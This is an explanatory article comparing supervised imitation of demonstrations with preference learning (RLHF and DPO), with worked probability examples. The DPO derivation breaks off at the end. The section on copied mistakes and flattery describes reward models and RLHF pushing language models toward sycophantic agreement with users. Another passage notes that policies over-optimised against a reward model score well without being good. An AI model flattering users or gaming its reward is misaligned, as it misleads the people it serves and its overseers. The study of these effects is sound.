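# Imitation learning and preference learning: absolute and relative training signals, and when they can be unified

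## Demonstrations, comparisons and the models trained on them

Imitation learning and preference learning both train a machine on human judgment. In imitation learning, people supply examples of good behaviour and the machine learns to reproduce them. In preference learning, people choose between two or more candidate behaviours and the machine learns to favour the ones they pick. Developers of large language models use both, usually one after the other. The two kinds of data can look almost alike, since each contains a prompt and a response that somebody approved of. But an example is evidence of how likely a particular response should be, while a comparison is only evidence of how likely one response should be relative to another, and both may be bad. How far training on one kind of data can replace training on the other depends on this difference, which takes a little probability theory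 to state precisely.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and the model assigns probabilities afresh. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

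π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as a trajectory. Much of the theory of preference learning instead treats the whole response as a single action.

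A product of hundreds of factors below one is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-likelihood log π(y | x), which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood is zero when the model is certain to give the response, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Four responses are enough to show what training does, although a real model spreads its probability over more than anyone could list. Suppose a prompt has only the responses A, B, C and D, and the model starts out as follows (logarithms are natural throughout).

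| Response | Probability | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| D | 0.10 | −2.30 |

People have contributed two pieces of data about this prompt. One person, trying to write a good answer, wrote B, which makes B a demonstration. Another compared A and B and preferred B, which makes a preference pair with B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. Nobody has judged C or D. The four probabilities must add up to one, so training cannot raise the probability of B without lowering that of A, C or D.

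### Imitating the demonstrators

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a pretrained model, one that has already learned to predict text from a very large general corpus, and adjusts it on a dataset D of demonstrations so as to minimise the average negative log-likelihood:

L_SFT = − E_(x,y)∼D [ log π(y | x) ]

The symbol E stands for the average over the dataset. With B as the only demonstration, the loss begins at 1.20 and reaches zero only when B has all the probability. If seven in ten demonstrators write B and three write C, the policy with the lowest loss gives B a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.3. SFT therefore trains the policy to match how often demonstrators give each answer, including their weaker ones.

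Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to map situations to the actions an expert took in them. Both have a known weakness. The expert's records cover only situations the expert encountered, so a learner that makes a small mistake can land in a situation for which it has no example, and its errors then compound. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe an early example. Three people each flew a set route 30 times in a flight simulator, producing about 90,000 recorded events. A program then turned each pilot's records into an autopilot made of simple rules. The autopilots flew very smoothly because the program had pruned away the pilots' inconsistencies, but they could fail entirely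 in situations outside the recorded range.

### The two directions of KL divergence

There is a more exact way to say what SFT aims at. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average runs over the distribution that stands first. Let q now be the distribution of the demonstrators' responses. The divergence KL(q ‖ π), with the target distribution first and the trained policy second, goes by the name of forward KL; KL(π ‖ q) is the reverse KL. Splitting the logarithm in the forward version gives

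KL(q ‖ π) = Σ_y q(y) log q(y) − Σ_y q(y) log π(y)

Only the last sum depends on the model, and with its minus sign it is the SFT loss. Minimising the SFT loss is therefore equivalent to minimising the forward KL to the demonstrators. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this equivalence as a proposition.

The direction matters a good deal when the model cannot match its target exactly. For this calculation only, suppose that half of the demonstrators write B and half write C, and consider two imperfect policies.

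| Policy | Forward KL(q ‖ π) | Reverse KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on each of A, B, C and D | 0.69 | infinite |
| everything on B | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL becomes infinite for the policy that never gives C because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio inside the logarithm grows without bound wherever the data has probability and the model has almost none. It only mildly penalizes the policy that wastes half its probability on A and D. Reverse KL has the opposite pattern. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. In reverse KL, the term for a response the policy never gives is zero, but the total penalty for leaving out C is still finite and positive, at 0.69 in the table. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore slightly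 overstates the case when it says that a policy can collapse onto a single mode without penalty under reverse KL. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) points out a drawback of mode-covering, which is that a model with limited capacity may spread its probability too thinly in trying to match everything its teacher does.

Papers differ in how they use the labels "forward" and "reverse". Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call the divergence "forward" when the policy is the first argument, which most other authors would call reverse. Checking the order of the arguments is therefore safer than relying on the name.

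### Learning from comparisons

Faithful imitation is not always desirable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. Training therefore has to indicate which of the model's possible answers are better, and comparisons are one way to do that.

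A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (for "win" and "lose"). Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous draft that apologises and offers a new deadline. The preference pair also contains a courteous answer, along with a rejected one that amounts to telling the professor that the student was busy. One could therefore always use the chosen response as a demonstration, even if its author did not mean it as a model answer.

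To learn from such pairs, researchers usually assume that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number that stands for how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference between two rewards. This is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Zeng and colleagues show that the logistic shape follows if people perceive each reward with an independent random error from the bell-like Gumbel distribution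 and pick whichever response seems better. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. Under the logistic formula alone, the chance of such mistakes would approach zero as the gap grows.

A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the preference pairs. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change it. For example, if judges prefer B to A 75% of the time, rewards of 1.1 for B and 0 for A fit their choices as well as −4.9 for B and −6 for A. Because comparisons don't determine a zero point, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human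 feedback*, chose one by shifting their reward model so that the demonstrations scored zero on average.

### From a reward model to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces in sequence. Ouyang and colleagues, who used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, began with SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, which produces between 6 and 36 comparisons per ranking, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. Finally they trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning: it wrote responses of its own to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to score higher. Leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text prediction, the objective of that last stage is to maximise

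E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, and a policy optimised too hard against it will produce responses that score well without being good. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety in the model's answers. In the four-response example, with the starting model as reference, a policy that always gives B has a divergence of log(1/0.30), or 1.20. It improves on the starting model under this objective only if its average reward is more than 1.20 β higher.

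The policy is the first argument of this divergence, so the penalty is a reverse KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that the whole objective amounts to minimising a reverse KL to a target distribution, the reference policy reweighted by reward. SFT and RLHF therefore differ in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL, which makes SFT mode-covering and RLHF mode-seeking. The SFT target is what the demonstrators wrote, while the RLHF target combines what the SFT model already writes with what the labellers liked.

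The results with InstructGPT made the sequence standard. Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, the SFT models above it, and the models also trained with RLHF highest. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. This is good evidence that adding a preference stage after SFT helps, but weak evidence that models learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations, since the final models were trained on both kinds of data and on more prompts.

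Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, both measured against the reference policy.

### How the two approaches came together

Imitation and comparison have separate origins. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer compares the specimens two at a time, and the proportion of judgments in which one is rated higher determines the distance between them on a scale. Thurstone used the normal curve, while Bradley and Terry used the logistic curve in 1952. He also noted that the origin of such a scale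 is arbitrary. Behaviour cloning came from work on control, including Dean Pomerleau's research around 1991 and the flight-simulator experiments of 1992. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought comparisons into deep reinforcement learning. Their judges compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Between 30 minutes and five hours of judging per task was enough to train the systems, in some cases to do things that would be hard for a person to demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. InstructGPT followed in 2022 and DPO in 2023. Jiang and colleagues report that in 2026 SFT still usually comes before preference training or reinforcement learning, though methods that mix the stages are gaining ground. Zhao and colleagues describe longer pipelines that include reinforcement learning on answers a program can check and distillation, in which one model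 learns from the outputs of another.

### Absolute and relative signals

Demonstrations and ratings are absolute signals because each concerns a single response. Comparisons are relative signals because they concern the difference between responses, and so are rankings, which are sets of comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a judgment that maps a single target to a value, such as a whole number from 1 to 10, and contrasts it with a preference between two targets. Ouyang and colleagues collected both kinds of signal. They had labellers rate single responses from 1 to 7 to evaluate their models, and trained the reward model on rankings.

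Ratings and demonstrations are both absolute signals, but they give a learner different information. A low rating marks a response as one to avoid, while a demonstration only provides a response to imitate. A demonstration can add a new response to the data, however, which a rating cannot do. Absolute signals can also be inaccurate. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, which is partly why people so often collect comparisons instead. The evidence that comparisons are easier to give is weaker than their popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues found them easier in some domains, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes the claim as an assumption. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and treats pairwise comparison as a very limited part of what people could tell a learning system.

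Subtracting two ratings from the same person always yields a comparison, but the comparison is not enough to recover the ratings. A labeller who prefers B to A may think B deserves a 9 and A an 8, or B a 2 and A a 1, and the preference pair is the same in both cases.

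## What a demonstration and a comparison each tell about what people want

A labeller who prefers B to A doesn't tell us how good either response is. Someone who writes B from scratch seems to tell us more, because they could have written anything. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a way to calculate how much more. It treats each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick options with a high reward. On this view, a demonstration and a comparison differ only in which options the person could choose from.

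### One formula for both signals

Let C be the choice set, meaning all the options open to the person. The probability that they pick option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ_{c′∈C} exp(β · r(c′))

Jeon and colleagues call this a reward-rational choice. β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time. This is not the β in the RLHF objective, which sets the strength of a penalty. The exponential form is an assumption. One argument for it is that, if we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best reward on average, the formula describes the most random behaviour consistent with that knowledge, so it adds no further assumptions.

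The theory comes from robotics, where it also covers a push that corrects a robot's arm or a hand on the off switch. Those cases need an extra step that translates the person's action into robot behaviour. Responses from a language model need no translation, and the two formulas follow directly. For a demonstration y, the choice set contains every possible response to the prompt:

P(y | r) = exp(β · r(x, y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(β · r(x, y′))

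For a comparison, it contains the two responses on the screen:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | r) = exp(β · r(x, y_w)) / [ exp(β · r(x, y_w)) + exp(β · r(x, y_l)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the second formula by its numerator gives σ( β · (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ), which is the Bradley–Terry model when β is 1.

A ranking of K responses lies between the two. The Plackett–Luce model treats it as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

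P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | r) = Π_{k=1}^{K−1} exp(β · r(x, y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(β · r(x, y_j))

With K = 2 this is the comparison formula. If K covers every possible response, the first factor is the demonstration formula.

The four responses A, B, C and D from the previous section give a numerical example of the difference. If β is 1 and the reward r of each response equals its log-probability, then exp(r) returns the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

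| What the person did | Options | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| wrote B | A, B, C, D | 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30 |
| picked B as the best of three | A, B, C | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
| preferred B to A | A, B | 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 |

A second reward function might agree with the first about A, B and D but give C a reward of 0.79 instead of −1.61. The likelihood of B as a demonstration then drops to 0.10, because a person with those rewards would usually have written C. The likelihood of B beating A stays at 0.43. The demonstration therefore favours the first reward function by three to one, while the comparison doesn't distinguish between them. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a small grid in which a robot can walk around a rug or across it to a goal. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives information about the rug but not the goal, whereas a demonstrated path gives information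 about both, since the demonstrator could also have stopped somewhere else.

### Neither signal has a zero point

A demonstration, like a comparison, does not determine the zero point of reward. If all four rewards rise by 5, every exponential grows by the same factor, e⁵, which cancels between the top and bottom of the demonstration formula. A person choosing the best of four excellent answers could therefore produce the same demonstrations as someone choosing the least bad of four poor ones. Demonstrations give absolute information about probabilities, but not about reward. They also do not determine the unit of reward, because β and r enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β does not change the likelihood of the data.

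Within this model, unlimited demonstrations would let us learn the probability of every response, and we could take logarithms to recover all the differences in reward. Unlimited comparisons would let us recover the same differences if chains of comparisons linked all the responses. So in practice, the two signals differ in what a limited amount of data covers.

Demonstrations alone also can't settle which words made a response good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers people who act in many steps and choose each step by an exponential rule. It proves that even complete knowledge of their behaviour would not reveal several kinds of change to the reward. One is potential shaping, which assigns a value to every intermediate situation and adds to each step's reward the rise or fall in that value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification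 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two reward functions produce the same behaviour of this sort exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a step while keeping its average the same. In text generation, redistribution hardly matters because a token has only one outcome, the text so far plus that token. Potential shaping does matter, because it can move reward from the end of a response to its opening words while changing the total for all responses to a prompt by the same constant.

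### How much information each can carry

A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information. With four possible responses, a demonstration carries at most 2 bits and a comparison of two responses at most 1. A full ranking of the four can carry 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders. Not every pair in a ranking adds a full bit. Ouyang and colleagues' largest rankings contain 36 comparisons but carry at most 18.5 bits, because most of the comparisons follow from the others.

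The gap is much wider for real text. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels, puts the information in a comparison at less than one bit and in a demonstration at potentially thousands of bits. Human error further reduces the information in a comparison. If a judge picks the better of two responses 75% of the time, and each was equally likely beforehand to be the better one, the judgment carries only 0.19 bits of information about which is better.

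Yet the same project found that comparisons could be more useful than demonstrations. The researchers compared models that summarized single passages. Some were trained only on demonstrations, and others on demonstrations first and then by reinforcement learning on comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations, and a model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Presumably most of the thousands of bits in a demonstration concern how to word a summary, which a model needs to learn only once. Jeon and colleagues found something similar in toy environments where the learner could request whichever feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons became better once the learner had a rough idea of the reward.

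### Options the demonstrator never had

The learner knows the choice set in a comparison but has to guess it in a demonstration, and a guess of "every possible response" probably includes options the person never considered. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study it in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like bright packaging and high prices.

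The same error can occur with the four responses. Suppose A is the best answer, but the demonstrator lacks the knowledge to write A or C. They then choose between B and D, and pick B with probability 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. A learner with the right choice set would conclude that B is probably better than D. A learner that assumes all four were available would also take the demonstration as evidence that B is better than A, which is false. SFT in effect makes this assumption, since it raises the probability of B at the expense of all other responses.

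Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm done when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. A simulated person chose the best path they could think of across a grid with patches of lava, and a learner inferred the reward while assuming a different set of paths. The median loss was zero in every class of error they tested, so the mistake was often harmless. They also prove that the losses average out to zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's or the learner's. When the best path was missing from the person's set but present in the learner's, and each set also contained paths that the other lacked, the largest losses were about ten times as large as when only one of these conditions held. In the extreme case, the learner takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and infers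 the opposite of what they want. These are small artificial worlds, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to what would happen with language models. But the most harmful condition, a best option that the person cannot supply, is common when people are asked to write model answers on a difficult subject.

### Time and skill

Comparisons take less time to collect than demonstrations when the text is short. In the book-summarising project, labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including the reading, a single comparison took about 40% less time than a demonstration. Giving labellers three summaries of the same passage spread the reading over three comparisons and cut the time for each to 1.8 minutes. For a whole book, comparisons save almost no time, because labellers spent over 12 hours reading before they could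 write or judge anything, and writing took only about one hour more.

Professional work falls in between. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts estimated that they took 404 minutes on average to produce the document or other deliverable. Graders spent 109 minutes reviewing when they first saw a task.

| Work | Producing it | Judging it |
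|---|---|---|
| Summary of a passage | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes, or 1.8 in batches |
| Summary of a whole book | over 13 hours | over 12 hours |
| Professional deliverable | 404 minutes | 109 minutes |

Judgments also take longer when there is more to read. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged the helpfulness or harmlessness of responses, taking just under a minute per judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time rose by only 9%, perhaps because they had already done most of the thinking to choose an answer.

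A comparison is not necessarily quicker than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated and compared image captions, taking around ten seconds per judgment. Comparing was not significantly faster, but the participants found it more natural and less ambiguous.

Skill is harder to measure. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited graders from the occupation in question, so judging the work required the same background as producing it. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) instead hired online workers both to write answers to 1,000 instructions and to compare responses. Its screening questions included how much a babysitter paid $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. These workers' demonstrations can be no better than what they are able to write.

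### Agreement between people, and between ratings and rankings

People often disagree about which response is better. Two labellers who had each read the same book agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of model-written summaries. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports 62.7% agreement for crowd workers judging chatbot responses. But two people answering at random would reach about 56%, because workers could answer "equal" and the scoring gave half a point when only one side did so.

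Bansal and colleagues mainly studied whether ratings and rankings lead to the same preferences. Thirteen workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in pairs. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one. The two methods gave different results on 59.4% of 500 pairs.

Most of these conflicts are mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. The ratings favoured one response and the direct comparison the other in only 14.2% of the pairs. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one in about two cases out of three. Agreement is still poor, however. The two methods matched on 40.6% of pairs, while two unrelated sets of judgments with the same shares of ties and wins would match on 33%.

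Some of the conflict may be disagreement between people, because different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. That can't explain all of it, since the language model GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgment itself and still produced conflicts on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, with outright reversals making up 8.9%. Seeing the alternative also seems to change the judgment. Bansal and colleagues also had annotators rate both responses side by side, and those ratings conflicted with the separate ratings just as often. In one example, the people comparing found one response dull and preferred a denser one, while the people rating marked the dense response down for ignoring the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rate every output and then rank them all in the same sitting, which should make the ratings and rankings more consistent but may hide conflicts between them.

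The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the models improved on random selection by 11.2 and 5.3 percentage points, respectively. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4.3 and 5 points. An evaluation that uses comparisons may therefore favour a model trained on comparisons, which is a reason for caution about experiments that test the two signals against each other.

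### Copied mistakes and rewarded flattery

Disagreement would do little harm if people's errors were random, since enough data would average them out. Errors in demonstrations can do more harm when they share a pattern. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on data in which half of the completions were wrong. When all the errors followed a single false rule, the model ranked the correct completion above the false one in 47% of pairs, no better than chance. When the errors came from ten different rules, it did so in 90% of pairs.

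The truth won in pairs because the errors were spread over ten rules, which made each particular error rarer. The errors together remained as common as before, and the total probability of the correct completions fell from 48% to 39% between those two conditions. A model can therefore appear to prefer the truth on a relative measure while its correct completions become less likely on an absolute one.

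Larger models also copy errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models reproduce factual errors from their training text, and that later training stages reduce some of them, such as common misconceptions. Imitation methods can also correct for unsystematic errors. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot arm trained on demonstrations from people who sometimes missed a puck learned to hit it every time, because the method looks for a simple policy that explains the trend in the demonstrations. This method would not remove the single false rule in the previous experiment, because that rule is itself a simple policy.

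The best-known systematic error in comparisons is favoring responses that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people, and reward models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written response that agrees with the user's mistake to one that corrects it. Selecting responses with the reward model used to train the chatbot Claude 2 produced more sycophantic responses than selecting with a version designed to avoid them.

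Later work suggests a narrower problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred responses in three preference datasets were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It concludes that the pressure to agree depends on the subject, whether the user is right and how the data was collected. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. That event alone doesn't show that human comparisons caused the flattery.

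Even a mild bias in comparisons can have a large effect, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases when flattering responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. Suppose judges prefer the flattering response to the honest one in 60% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the flattering response a reward 0.41 higher than the honest one. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β), up to a common factor, where β here is the strength of the KL penalty. If β is 0.1 and the two responses start out equally likely, the flattering one ends up with a probability of about 98%. If 60% of demonstrators had written the flattering response, SFT would have given it a probability of only 60%.

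### Judging what one cannot produce

The case for comparisons, despite all this, is that people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. An exact imitator of human demonstrators can't outdo the best of them. For models to become better than their teachers at a task while the teachers still have a say in what counts as better, the teachers have to judge work beyond their own ability. The simulated backflip that Christiano and colleagues trained by comparison is a small example. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* cites another, an earlier project in which a model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to human ones. It adds that those human summaries came from Reddit and were often poor, so the model had not beaten careful writers.

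Judging also has limits, which are easy to miss because a judge can always pick one of the responses. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes annotators as commonly settling on a preference after skimming the first few paragraphs of a long report. A judge who does this is choosing between the parts they read, so it is wrong to treat the two full reports as the choice set. The project required its 16 annotators to note what the question asked for, read both reports in full and reread them side by side before choosing.

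Comparing factual answers takes even more work. *WebGPT* (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, and its full comparison procedure had judges mark how well the evidence supported each claim in an answer. For most of the project, judges had to follow the full procedure only 10% of the time and could otherwise skip to the final verdict. The flattery results suggest that skipping these checks is risky, since a convincing error may look as good as a correct answer to someone who doesn't check.

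The book-summarising project split the task into steps so that people could judge the work more easily. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and labellers judged each step against its input text without reading the book. This made a 12-hour job manageable, but nobody checked the intermediate summaries against the whole story. When people did read entire books, they gave the final summaries much lower ratings than any individual step had received, because errors had accumulated.

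## How the imitation loss and the DPO loss change a model

Demonstrations and comparisons affect a model only through a loss, a formula that measures how badly the model fits them. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and training repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. In the four-response example, B is both the demonstration and the chosen response of the preference pair, so we can work out exactly how the two losses differ when both favour the same answer.

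### The gradient of the imitation loss

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

π(y | x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_{y′} exp(z_{y′})

A real model has a logit for every possible next token. To keep the example small, suppose that each of the four whole responses has its own logit, which training can adjust directly. The log-likelihood of the demonstrated response y is then z_y − log Σ_{y′} exp(z_{y′}). It rises at the rate 1 − π(y) as y's own logit goes up, and falls at the rate π(y′) as the logit of another response y′ goes up. In one line,

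∇_z log π(y | x) = e_y − π(· | x)

where e_y is a list with a 1 for y and a 0 for every other response. Imitation therefore moves the logits by the demonstrated response minus the model's current probabilities.

For the demonstration B, these movements are −0.40 for A, +0.70 for B, −0.20 for C and −0.10 for D. One step of size 1 adds them to the logits, which raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.536 and lowers A to 0.238, C to 0.145 and D to 0.080. Imitation lowers C and D although nobody has judged them. It also reduces the likelier alternatives by a larger proportion, so A loses 40% of its probability and D loses 20%.

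With many demonstrations, the average movement is q − π, where q is the share of demonstrators who wrote each response. This is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those shares, so training has a definite stopping point. If everyone wrote B, the model approaches certainty more and more slowly. The second step in the example raises B's logit by only 0.46, because B's probability is already 0.536.

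The loss gives every demonstration the same weight, whatever its quality. Suppose a careless demonstrator wrote D, the worst of the four. That demonstration would raise D's logit by 0.90, more than the 0.70 increase for B, because the model initially gave D a lower probability. An unexpected mistake can therefore change the model more than an ordinary good answer, unless someone removes the bad demonstrations or gives them less weight.

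### How errors build up in imitation

For a real model, the same gradient applies at every position in the text. It is the demonstrated token minus the model's next-token probabilities, which depend on the preceding words. A demonstrator wrote those words during SFT, but the model writes them itself when it answers a user.

This is how the errors of behaviour cloning compound in text. A model that gets a birth year wrong early in a biography may then give the wrong age at every later event. A long answer is likely to contain a slip even if slips are rare. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being a slip, 63% of 100-token responses and 99% of 500-token responses would contain at least one, though many slips do no harm.

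How much performance this can cost depends on how one measures the imitation error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) compares two losses for a learner that copies an expert over H steps, when the total reward is at most R. One simply counts the share of steps on which the learner and the expert act differently. If training leaves that share ε above its minimum, the learner can fall short of the expert's reward by R · H · ε, so the same error rate does more damage in a longer task. The other is the logarithmic loss that SFT uses. There, an error of ε costs at most some constant multiple of

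R · ( log(|Π| / δ) / n + ε )

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The number of steps doesn't appear.

This is good news for SFT, but long responses are still harder to imitate than short ones. The ε in the second result must refer to the log-likelihood of a whole sequence, which is a sum over its steps, so a model that is slightly wrong at every token has a large ε when the response is long. The result also concerns an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, unlike people writing answers. It does establish that a model whose distribution over whole responses is close to the demonstrators' will not perform drastically worse when it generates its own responses.

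### Deriving the DPO loss

The DPO loss comes from the RLHF objective:

E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The derivation begins by finding the policy that maximises this objective for a known reward. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into a single sum:

−β Σ_y π(y | x) log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), turns them into a proper distribution:

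π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore π_r, which confirms the formula used earlier to calculate how far RLHF can amplify flattery.

For example, suppose β is 1, B has a reward of 1.10 and the other three responses have a reward of 0. Since exp(1.10) is about 3, the probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.40, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.10. Their total, Z, is 1.6, and dividing by it gives a policy of 0.25, 0.5625, 0.125 and 0.0625.

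For a real model, nobody can add up Z, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

In the example, B's log-ratio is log(0.5625 / 0.30), or 0.63, and A's is log(0.25 / 0.40), or −0.47. Adding log Z, which is 0.47, to each log-ratio recovers the original rewards of 1.10 for B and 0 for A.

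The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log [ π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

The last step replaces the optimal policy π_r with the policy π that is being trained, and chooses π to make the observed preferences as likely as possible:

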